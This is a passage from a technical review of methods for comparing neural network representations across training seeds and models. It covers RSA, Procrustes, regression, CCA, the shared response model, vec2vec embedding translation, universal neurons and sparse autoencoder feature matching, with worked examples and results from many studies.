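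The first layers agreed closely, but agreement dropped with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C (a correlation of 0.67) and 71% in All-CNN-7 (0.84). Training networks on separate sets of images from the same categories produced differences about as large as changing the seed did. The team repeated the test on ten instances of AlexNet, a larger network that earlier studies had often compared with brains, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. Agreement was lowest in a late layer called fc6, at 62%, and rose back to 84% in the second-to-last layer.

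To find where the disagreement came from, Mehrer and colleagues averaged the responses to the 100 images in each category and compared the distances between the ten category centres. In the final layer of All-CNN-C, the shared variance was 0.88 for the centres and 0.44 for single images. Because averaging cancels a lot of variation and could raise agreement by itself, they also averaged random groups of 100 images. The shared variance was then lower, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.81. When they used only distances between images of the same category, agreement fell with depth much as it had for the whole matrix.

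A classifier's training error barely depends on how a layer arranges images within a category, so training can leave that arrangement undetermined. Suppose a layer of 192 units feeds ten category scores, each a weighted sum of the units. The scores depend on at most ten directions in the layer, so the layer's response to an image can change along at least 182 others without changing any score. Even along those ten, a small change makes almost no difference to the training error once a dog photograph's score for "dog" is far above its other scores. Two networks can therefore classify the same hundred photographs as dogs but differ in which ones they place close together, as P and Q did. This difference also affects distances between categories, because the distance from a dog to a truck depends on where each lies within its own category.

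The objective doesn't fix the arrangement of the categories either. The centres probably agree because images of cats look more like images of dogs than images of trucks, and every network learns this similarity. The training history fits this explanation. Agreement between instances was high after the first pass through the training data and fell as accuracy rose (the correlation was −0.91). Even in the earliest passes, the centres agreed better than single images did.

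The 44% figure depends on the choice of distance. With Euclidean distance, the same layer gave about 0.74 for single images and 0.95 for centres. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that overall differences in activation strength, which correlation distance ignores, may explain part of the higher agreement. But centres still gave higher agreement than single images, and agreement declined with depth for every distance they tried.

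Training can also supply some of the missing constraint. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, raised the shared variance for single images to 65% at a rate of 60%. At a rate of 80%, agreement fell even between the centres, to 0.74.

### The seed test on language models

Next-token prediction might constrain the arrangement of inputs more than image classification does. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small scale by training tiny GPT-style models with two hidden layers on an artificial language, with ten instances for each of several objectives. Between seeds, the dissimilarity matrices of the next-token predictors correlated at 0.71 in both layers. The correlations were 0.76 and 0.78 for models that learned to judge grammaticality from corrective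 feedback, and 0.73 and 0.70 for models that learned the same task from rewards.

Squaring these correlations gives roughly 48% to 60% shared variance, within the range that Mehrer and colleagues found in the deeper layers of image classifiers. Next-token prediction did not produce more consistent distances than classification here, but the models and the language are far too small to show whether this holds for large models. Changing the objective altered the distances much more than changing the seed did. The distance matrices of a next-token predictor and a model trained to judge grammaticality correlated at only 0.08.

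Yang and colleagues also compared every instance with fMRI recordings from 102 people who were learning the same language, and mapped where in the brain each one matched. The next-token predictors gave nearly the same map whatever the seed, with an average correlation of about 0.86. The feedback-trained models had slightly more consistent dissimilarity matrices, but their brain maps correlated at only 0.11 and 0.13, so a brain comparison based on one feedback-trained instance would have been close to meaningless. A correlation of 0.77 between two matrices leaves about 40% of the variance unshared, and that remainder can determine how each model compares with a third system.

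The evidence for larger models is more about what information can be read from their representations than about the distances between inputs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying both the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained probes for seven properties of text, including parts of speech and sentiment, and found similar results across runs. This suggests that the runs encode these properties about equally well, but the distances between inputs may still differ, as with networks A and C. The runs' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

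CKA scores between language models trained from different seeds need to be compared with a baseline before they count as evidence of shared learning. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) reports an average score of 0.67 between two models with untrained weights.

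## Fitting a map from one representation to another

An alignment map translates one system's responses into the other's, whereas a high RSA or CKA score only indicates that the two systems arrange the inputs similarly. Researchers fit the map on inputs for which they have both systems' responses, then apply it to new inputs. If the translated responses are close to the real ones, the two representations are the same up to a map of that kind.

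The kind of map being fitted is a hypothesis about how the two representations are related. Rotations (including reflections) are a small subset of linear maps, which are a small subset of all functions. The best map from a broader set always fits the data used for fitting at least as well as the best map from a narrower set within it, so a good fit is stronger evidence when the set is narrow.

### The best rotation

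Let $X$ and $Y$ be response matrices with equal numbers of units, after subtracting each unit's mean. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation that brings $X$ closest to $Y$:

$$\hat{Q} = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert Y - XQ \rVert_F^2.$$

Multiplying out the square leaves only one term that depends on $Q$, so minimising the error means maximising the trace of $Y^\top XQ$. As Kornblith and colleagues show, the solution comes from the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$. This splits the table of covariances between the two systems' units into a rotation, a set of stretches $\sigma_i$ (the diagonal of $\Sigma$) and another rotation. The best $Q$ is $UV^\top$, the same product without the stretches, and the remaining squared error is

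$$\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y\rVert_F^2 - 2\sum_i \sigma_i.$$

For networks A and B, both stretches are 2 and both squared lengths are 4, so the error is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. For A and C, the stretches are 6 and 2 and the squared lengths are 4 and 20, so the error is 4 + 20 − 16 = 8. The best rotation leaves A unchanged, and all the error comes from the unit that C stretches.

Fitting a rotation and comparing similarity tables are equivalent tests for a perfect match. Lu and colleagues prove that two systems have identical tables of dot products if and only if both are rotations of one underlying representation. The scores differ for imperfect matches because Procrustes sums the $\sigma_i$, while the numerator of linear CKA sums their squares, which gives the largest $\sigma_i$ more influence.

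Williams and colleagues, whose recipe for choosing allowed transformations appeared earlier, use the square root of the Procrustes error as a "shape distance" between networks. It is a true metric. It is zero only for representations that match after a rotation, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality. To prove the inequality, let $Q_1$ be the rotation that brings $Y$ closest to $X$, and $Q_2$ the one that brings $Z$ closest to $Y$. Then

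$$d(X,Z) \le \lVert X - ZQ_2Q_1\rVert \le \lVert X - YQ_1\rVert + \lVert YQ_1 - ZQ_2Q_1\rVert = d(X,Y) + d(Y,Z).$$

The final equality holds because rotating by $Q_1$ doesn't change lengths. A general linear map can change lengths, so the proof fails for it. A distance with these properties is much safer for clustering many networks or finding a network's nearest neighbors.

Williams and colleagues also define an angular version that ignores overall size. The cosine of the angle is $\sum_i\sigma_i$ divided by the product of the two matrices' lengths. For A and C, the cosine is 8 / (2 × 4.47) = 0.89, so the angle is 27 degrees.

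### Linear regression

Linear regression drops the requirement that lengths stay the same. It fits each unit of $X$ as a weighted sum of $Y$'s units and reports the share of variance that the fit explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

A and C now match perfectly, because the weights can triple a unit's activation. Neuroscientists use the same kind of fit to test how well a network predicts brain recordings.

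A score computed on the fitting data is too high. With $d$ units of pure noise and $n$ inputs, the expected $R^2$ is roughly $d/n$, so 500 random units would "explain" about half the variance in any network's responses to 1,000 photographs. Researchers avoid this by fitting $B$ on some inputs and computing $R^2$ on others, where a useless map scores about zero or below.

The problem is worse when there are at least as many units as inputs, the case behind Kornblith and colleagues' earlier objection to measures that ignore every invertible linear map. Suppose three networks, E, F and G, have three units each and respond to three photographs:

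| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| F | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| G | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0.1, 0) |

F places the cat very close to the dog, and G places it very close to the truck. But E's response matrix is the identity, so multiplying it by F's matrix gives F's, and multiplying it by G's gives G's. Both matrices are invertible, so a measure that ignores invertible linear maps must treat all three networks as the same.

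Kornblith and colleagues' theorem generalises this. Let $X$ and $Y$ have $n$ rows and $p \ge n$ columns, with linearly independent rows, and let $s$ be a similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps of its first argument. Then $s(X,Z) = s(Y,Z)$ for every $Z$. The proof adds rows below $X$ to span the remaining directions, which gives a square invertible matrix $X'$, and does the same to $Y$ to get $Y'$. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and satisfies $XA = Y$, so $s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$.

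Held-out scoring gets around the theorem but requires another assumption. With fewer fitting inputs than units, infinitely many maps fit perfectly, so researchers need a rule for choosing one, usually a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes low-variance directions harder to use than high-variance ones, so linearly transforming a representation can now change the score. Kornblith and colleagues accept that such a penalty improves predictions on new data, but object that it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

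### When prediction works in only one direction

Regression scores depend on which network predicts the other. Suppose network H has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, and network J has only a copy of H's first unit. H predicts J perfectly, but J explains only half of H's variance. This suggests that H contains everything in J and something else.

These networks also show why unexplained variance is a poor measure of distance. The distance from K to J should be no more than the distance from K to H plus the distance from H to J. But unexplained variance is 50% when K predicts H, 0% when H predicts J, and 100% when K predicts J.

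Regression scores can be just as lopsided when the two networks have the same number of units. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be uncorrelated signals with equal variance, and let network M have the units $10u$ and $v$, and network N the units $10w$ and $u$. N predicts 99% of M's variance, because the shared signal $u$ accounts for nearly all of it. M predicts only 1% of N's variance, because $u$ accounts for very little of it. Averaging the two scores would give 0.5 and hide this asymmetry, so a regression result should always be reported with its direction.

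### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) removes the asymmetry by applying a linear map to each representation. It finds a weighted sum of $X$'s units and a weighted sum of $Y$'s units that correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search, requiring each new pair to be uncorrelated with the previous ones. If the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are perpendicular, have unit length, and span the same spaces as the columns of $X$ and $Y$, the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. The usual summary is the mean of the $\rho_i$ or of their squares.

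This amounts to giving every direction equal variance before looking for the best rotation, which is why CCA counts faint directions as much as dominant ones. Two variants try to correct this:

- Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), from Raghu and colleagues in 2017, first discards each system's low-variance directions, keeping enough to explain a fixed share of the variance, often 99%.
- Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), from Morcos and colleagues in 2018, keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean of the $\rho_i$ with a weighted one. The weight of each canonical direction is $\alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert\langle h_i, x_j\rangle\rvert$, where $h_i$ holds the inputs' positions along it and $x_j$ is the $j$th unit of $X$.

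Suppose two networks each have a strong unit and a weak unit, and the strong unit has 100 times the variance of the weak one. The networks share one unit exactly, and all other pairs of units are uncorrelated.

| Measure | They share the strong unit | They share the weak unit |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean of $\rho_i^2$) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Linear regression ($R^2$) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
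| Procrustes (cosine) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

PWCCA is closely related to regression. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the dot products in $\alpha_i$ and the correlations turns PWCCA into the regression score.

The variants did badly in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on small convolutional networks, although they look sensible in this example. SVCCA found the corresponding layer 9.9% or 15.1% of the time, depending on how it averaged the correlations, and no other variance threshold helped. PWCCA found it 11.1% of the time, far less often than regression and linear CKA. One likely reason is that PWCCA and regression weight directions by their variance in only one of the two systems. They can still count a match fully when the matching direction in the other system barely varies, whereas CKA weights by both variances.

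The ranking did not hold for transformers. Kornblith and colleagues took activations at four points, and at three of them PWCCA matched sublayers more often than linear CKA did.

### Nonlinear maps

If two networks each give a distinct response to every input, a lookup table can convert one set of responses into the other without error. The fact that some nonlinear map exists is therefore almost no evidence that the networks are similar. Kornblith and colleagues make a related argument against using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one response reduces uncertainty about another, whether or not the relationship is linear. If every layer of a network is invertible, each layer retains all the information about the input, so mutual information is the same for every pair of layers.

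How well a map works on new inputs does count as evidence, preferably when those inputs are of a kind absent from the fitting data. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on models that handle both images and text. Each model has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, and training raises the dot product $\langle f(x), g(y)\rangle$ when caption $y$ belongs to image $x$ and lowers it otherwise. Images and captions nevertheless end up in separate regions of the space, so a map that works for images could easily fail for text.

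Gupta and colleagues gave the same images to two independently trained models and solved the Procrustes problem to find the rotation that best aligned their image vectors. They then applied that rotation to text vectors, which they had not used to fit it. They tried three pairs of models: two versions of CLIP trained on different data, CLIP with SigLIP, and CLIP with FLAVA. On photographs of pet breeds, the rotation raised the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same image from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. It also brought the two models' text vectors much closer together. Images from 10 to 15 breeds were enough to fit the rotation, and a rotation fitted on pets also worked on a general collection of objects.

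The cosine similarities probably overstate the fit a little. Gupta and colleagues subtract each model's mean vector before rotating and then add the target's mean back, so every translated vector shares a component with every target vector. This affects the classification results less, and they also held up.

General linear maps and small neural networks fitted the images better than the rotation did, but they transferred worse to text. Part of the reason is that text generally needs a different linear map from images. Suppose two models assign the same dot product to every image-text pair, and a linear map $A$ turns the first model's image vectors $f$ into the second's, so $\tilde{f} = Af$. Their text vectors $g$ and $\tilde{g}$ must then satisfy $\langle Af, \tilde{g}\rangle = \langle f, g\rangle$, which requires $\tilde{g} = A^{-\top}g$ when the models have the same width. The text map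 $A^{-\top}$ equals $A$ exactly when $A$ is a rotation, so an unconstrained $A$ can fit the images perfectly and still transfer poorly to text.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that, because both models output vectors of length 1, $A$ must be a rotation if the dot products agree on a small set of anchor images and texts and the images are varied enough. Their experiments mostly test classification, so they leave open how well the map preserves finer distinctions.

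### One common space for many subjects

With ten people or ten networks, it is easier to assume one common response and fit a map from it to each subject than to fit a map for all 45 pairs. Haxby and colleagues introduced this approach to brain imaging in 2011 and called it hyperalignment. Participants watch the same film, and Procrustes rotations bring their voxel patterns into a common space. Kumar, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *BrainIAK* that when brains are aligned by anatomy alone, classifiers that work within one person often do worse on another.

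The shared response model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2015, also reduces the number of dimensions. With inputs (or time points) as rows, it fits

$$\min_{S,\,W_1,\ldots,W_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert X_i - S W_i^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } W_i^\top W_i = I_k.$$

$S$ is the common response, with one column for each of $k$ shared features. Each subject $i$ has its own matrix $W_i$, whose columns are perpendicular and have unit length. Each column holds the weights that combine many voxels into one feature. One way to fit the model is to alternate between finding each $W_i$ with $S$ fixed, which is a Procrustes problem, and setting $S$ to the average of the $X_iW_i$ with the $W_i$ fixed.

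Kumar and colleagues point out that projecting data into the common space raises intersubject correlation by design, so a fair test needs data not used in the fit. On such data, classifiers trained across people often do as well as classifiers trained within one person, and sometimes better. They can do better because the common space filters out noise and pooling people provides more training data, not because brain responses are more consistent between people than within one person.

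Lu and colleagues applied the model to the 40 image classifiers described earlier, which were small convolutional networks and deeper ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The fitting procedure is not guaranteed to reach the best solution, so they first checked that it could find rotations. They multiplied one network's activations by ten random rotations, and the model recovered the common structure.

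For each real layer, they fitted the model on some images that the networks had not seen in training and scored it on others. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the common response explained 91% of the variance for CIFAR-10 and 89% for CIFAR-100. It explained less in their earlier layers and in ResNet18.

Lu and colleagues' conclusion that different networks have the same geometry seems too strong. If we fit the model to networks A and C with $k=2$, it explains 83% of the variance even though C stretches one of its two units threefold. Networks could therefore differ by distortions of this kind even when the model explains 91% of the variance.

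Their result also seems to conflict with Mehrer and colleagues' finding that agreement between seeds falls with depth, but the two studies used different scores. Variance explained depends mostly on the strongest directions, which in the last layer of a classifier probably separate the categories. Mehrer and colleagues' correlation distances gave more weight to the arrangement of images within a category, which varies more from seed to seed.

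### Maps without paired inputs

All of these maps require researchers to show both systems the same inputs. Learning a map without pairs would be more impressive, because researchers would have to match the points in two clouds of responses using only the clouds' shapes. Translation researchers did this with word embeddings, the vectors that models learn for words. According to *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018), most methods fitted a linear map between two languages using a dictionary of a few thousand entries, but some later ones achieved comparable results with no dictionary.

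*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to models that turn a whole passage into one vector. Its method, vec2vec, trains on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a different million, all from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia text. It encodes both sets into a shared space and decodes them into either model's format.

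Part of the training is adversarial: a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. This makes the two sets of vectors similar overall, but individual vectors could still be matched to the wrong counterparts. Jha and colleagues therefore penalize the translator for changing a vector when encoding and decoding it in its own format, for failing to return it to its starting point after a round trip through the other format, and for changing the dot products between vectors. In one pair of models, removing either the round-trip or the dot-product penalty cut accuracy from 91% to 0%.

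Jha and colleagues tested translation in all 20 directions among five models. They split 65,536 new passages into batches of 8,192 and checked whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other passage in the batch. This was true in 82% to 100% of cases. Six of the directions are weak evidence because they connect three models built on BERT, an older language model, and these models' vectors already matched 99% to 100% of the time without translation. The three models probably started from the same trained weights. In the other 14 directions, untranslated vectors matched 0% of the time, so vec2vec had found a real correspondence.

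Average cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether a map matches vectors correctly. When translating from one model, Granite, to another, GTE, vec2vec reached a cosine of 0.87 and an accuracy of 95%, while a baseline that tried to match the two sets of vectors directly reached a cosine of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0%. Vectors from such models share a large component, so even a wrong match can have a high cosine.

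The translators worked less well on material unlike their training data. For medical records, accuracy in the 14 harder directions ranged from 1% to 60%. Accuracy for translation to and from CLIP, which was trained partly on images, ranged from 0 to 72%. It was 72% from CLIP to Granite but 35% in the other direction. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

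A failed translator is therefore weak evidence that two models differ. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, shows this with a method that does without adversarial training. It uses the similarity tables from the previous section in reverse. There, researchers knew which inputs corresponded and measured how well the tables agreed. Dar searches for the correspondence that makes them agree best:

1. Subtract each model's mean vector, scale every vector to length 1, and group each model's vectors into 20 clusters.
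2. Compute the table of cosines between cluster centres for each model, $S^A$ and $S^B$, and look for the reordering $\pi$ of the second model's clusters that maximises $\sum_{ij} S^A_{ij}S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$.
3. Describe every passage by its cosines to the matched centres. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times and join the descriptions together, so that a few bad matches do little harm.
4. Pair each vector from one model with the average of the 50 vectors from the other whose descriptions are most similar, and solve the Procrustes problem for these approximate pairs.
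5. Translate, find new neighbours and refit, many times over. The final map is a running average of rotations, so it is linear but not exactly a rotation.

Dar used 60,000 passages, set aside 8,192 for testing and split the rest between the two models with no overlap. Accuracy was 96% to 100% in all 20 directions. In the two directions where vec2vec had done worst (82% and 84%), Dar reached 96% and 98%. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. For one pair of models, the method often settled on a worse solution until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30. Even then it sometimes failed in one direction, with accuracy falling to about 90%. Both halves of the data came from the same collection, so these results don't show whether the clusters would correspond if the two models had processed different kinds of text.

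Near-perfect accuracy also doesn't mean that the translated vectors nearly match the true ones. After the final step, the average cosine between them was between 0.49 and 0.71, with the common component removed. For vectors of length 1, the best uniform scaling of the translation explains a share of the variance equal to the square of the average cosine, which here is 24% to 50%. A map fitted on real pairs might explain more. Picking the right passage out of 8,192 requires only that the correct vector be closer to the translated one than the others are, which can happen even when half or more of the variance is unexplained.

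## Matching single units and features across networks

Networks A and B from the first example get a perfect score on any measure that ignores rotation, even though no unit in one matches a unit in the other. A stricter hypothesis is that separately trained networks learn the same individual units. If one network has a unit for dog ears, the other would also have one somewhere in its layer.

Training may favour some axes over others, which would make single units more likely to match across networks. Kornblith and colleagues' point that the next layer can absorb a rotation suggests instead that one set of axes is as good as another. But most layers also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, as Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance*. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Rotating the values before that step changes which of them become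 zero, and the next layer generally can't undo this.

### Pairing the units

*Convergent Learning* tested this on four networks modelled on AlexNet, which differed only in random seed and reached 58.65% to 58.84% accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers computed the unit-by-unit correlation table described earlier over the whole validation set, then used it to pair units in two ways. In semi-matching, each unit is paired with its most correlated partner, so several units can share the same partner. In one-to-one matching, each partner can be used only once, and an algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total correlation.

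In the first layer, which has 96 units, the semi-matched correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. One-to-one matching and semi-matching chose the same partner for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse, possibly because the networks have different numbers of units for the same job. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

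One-to-one matching also requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams remove this restriction by letting a unit split its match among several partners. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of $X$ and unit $j$ of $Y$, their score is

$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r_{ij},$$

where the entries of $P$ are not negative, each row sums to $1/N_X$ and each column to $1/N_Y$, with $N_X$ and $N_Y$ the numbers of units. For layers of equal size, the best $P$ is a one-to-one matching and $s$ is the average correlation of the pairs. The soft-matching distance uses the same constraints but minimises the squared distance between the paired units' responses:

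$$d(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_P \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2}.$$

If every unit's responses have mean 0 and length 1, then $\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2 = 2-2r_{ij}$, so $d^2 = 2-2s$ and the same $P$ solves both problems. The distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

Semi-matching has neither property, and it tends to give wide layers higher scores. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ have three units each, all six uncorrelated with one another, and $Z$ consists of one copy of each. Semi-matching scores $X$ and $Z$ at 1, $Y$ and $Z$ at 1, and $X$ and $Y$ at 0. In soft matching, each unit of $X$ has a third of the total weight, but each unit of $Z$ can receive only a sixth. Each unit of $X$ can therefore place only half its weight on its copy, and the score for $X$ and $Z$ is 0.5.

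### Rotating one network as a baseline

Two networks can have a high matching score without sharing axes. If B's layer is a copy of A's two-unit layer rotated by 45 degrees, its axes are as far from A's as possible, but each unit in A still has a correlation of 0.71 with a unit in B. In a large layer, some units will also correlate with any given unit by chance. The useful baseline is a randomly rotated copy of the other network, which has the same geometry and information but arbitrary axes. If the real units match better than the rotated ones, the two networks' axes must have something in common.

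Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's representation by drawing a random rotation $Q$ and computing $s(XQ^\alpha, Y)$ as $\alpha$ rose from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (full rotation). For image classifiers trained from different seeds, the score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer. It also fell with rotation when the two networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training data (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). This is good evidence that the networks' axes agree more than they would by chance, but the score is an average over units, so a minority of well-matched units could account for the result.

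The stricter score can also separate models that regression does not. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with fMRI recordings from four people who had seen the same 1,000 photographs. Regression gave similar scores across models and brain regions, while soft matching favoured convolutional networks over transformers as models of the ventral stream, a visual pathway associated with recognising objects. Under soft matching, all four classifiers also matched the ventral stream better than two other visual pathways. However, the comparison matched units to voxels rather than to single cells.

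### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted the individual units that recur. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other four, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron $i$ they then computed the excess correlation,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\Big),$$

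where $m$ runs over the other four models, $\rho^m_{ij}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}$ is the same quantity after an approximately random rotation of each layer of model $m$. They called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues expected these models to give the most favourable conditions for finding shared neurons because they had the same architecture and data.

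The remaining 98.7% of neurons are not necessarily unique to one network. A neuron whose correlation with its best partners is 0.65, compared with 0.2 after rotation, has an excess of 0.45 and falls below the threshold. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled. Still, the result rules out the idea that two language models contain mostly the same neurons in a different order.

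The universal neurons also have unusually large weights and are active rarely but strongly, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. Some respond when the previous token contains a comma, for example, and others to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that universal neurons appear early and become more common, especially in deeper layers. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints, and switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse.

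Work on image models has looked for matching units in networks that differ much more from one another. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched eight models, including classifiers, models trained on captions, and image generators. Its method correlates units over images and positions within each image, and keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five nearest neighbours in the other model. A set of units counts as a Rosetta Neuron if one unit in a generator has such a partner in every other model compared. After near-duplicates were merged, around 50 concepts typically remained, such as contours, skin tone and parts of objects.

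Fifty concepts is few for models with thousands of units, but the count can't be compared directly with the percentages for GPT-2, because one concept can involve several units and the nearest-neighbour rule ranks candidates without requiring a minimum correlation. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of Rosetta Neurons in language models too, including some shared by Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

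### Features instead of units

Single units may be the wrong thing to match. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, with only a few features active at a time. Two networks could then have the same features even if none of their units match.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

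$$h = \sigma(Wx+b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j h_j d_j + b',$$

where $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU. The list $h$ is usually much longer than $x$. Each vector $d_j$ is one entry in the learned dictionary, and $h_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most of $h$ at zero. It does this either through a penalty on the size of the activations (an L1 penalty) or by keeping only the $k$ largest (TopK).

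An SAE for network A could use four features, one pointing to each corner of the square, so that exactly one is active for each input. An SAE for network B could use the same four directions rotated by 45 degrees, again with exactly one active for each input. Each feature in A would then correlate at 1 with its counterpart in B, although the two networks' units correlate at no more than 0.71.

For two SAEs on different models, the vectors $d_j$ lie in unrelated spaces, so researchers pair the features by their activations on the same text. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each feature in one model with the most correlated feature in the other. They discarded features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens. They also discarded pairs whose most activating tokens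 had no word in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. They then compared the two sets of $d_j$ with SVCCA and RSA, using the paired features, rather than inputs, as the rows of each matrix.

Their best-known comparison is between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. SVCCA gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings of the same features, and RSA gave 0.195, against about 0.0004. Both are far above chance, but the low RSA score means the distances between features agree only weakly. The scores also cover only the feature pairs that passed the filters, typically about 20%. For two Llama 3 models, 7% passed, and SVCCA gave 0.3.

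Groups of features with related meanings often scored higher. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs within the group. In a comparison of two Gemma models, however, the score for the 21 country features did not differ significantly from the scores for shuffled pairs.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

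If most features of model 1 have no partner in model 2, the models may differ, or the two SAEs may have divided similar activations differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the second possibility by training several SAEs on one model, keeping the activations and data order the same and changing only the SAE's seed.

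Because all the dictionaries describe the same space, Paulo and Belrose could compare directions by their cosine. They found the best one-to-one matching twice, once for the vectors $d_j$ and once for the rows of $W$. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Few such matches could arise by chance, because in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, even the best of 32,768 random directions would usually have a cosine below 0.2 with a given feature.

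Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. In a comparison of nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The shared fraction fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training.

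Earlier studies had reported that more than 90% of features recurred across seeds in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1. Unshared features can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test scored that description 0.865 out of 1.

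These results limit what a failure to match can show. SAEs trained on two different networks could match as well as two SAEs trained on one network only if the networks shared everything, and even then more than half the features might lack a partner. A cross-model study therefore needs to compare its score with the within-model score, using the same kind and size of SAE and the same matching rule.

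Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. The unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but groups of them reflected low-dimensional subspaces that did recur.

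Suppose, for example, that part of a network's activity is spread evenly around a circle. An SAE can reconstruct this activity perfectly with three directions 120 degrees apart, using the nearest two for each point. An SAE with another seed might do the same with all three directions turned by 60 degrees. The nearest features across the two SAEs then have a cosine of only 0.5, so none of them count as shared under the rule above. The SAEs span the same plane with different features, which brings back the rotation problem that SAEs were supposed to avoid.

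Others have tried to make the dictionaries more consistent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes a constraint on the SAE's weights, and Paulo and Belrose cite an earlier method that trains two SAEs together and forces them to align. Such methods could make SAEs more practical, but if training forces SAEs to agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence about the network.

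Another response is to test what a feature does. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) checks whether removing a feature has the same effect on the output as removing its match from another SAE. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, describes the location of causal effects as stable across network seeds, even though matched features from different SAE seeds have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35.

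### One dictionary for several models

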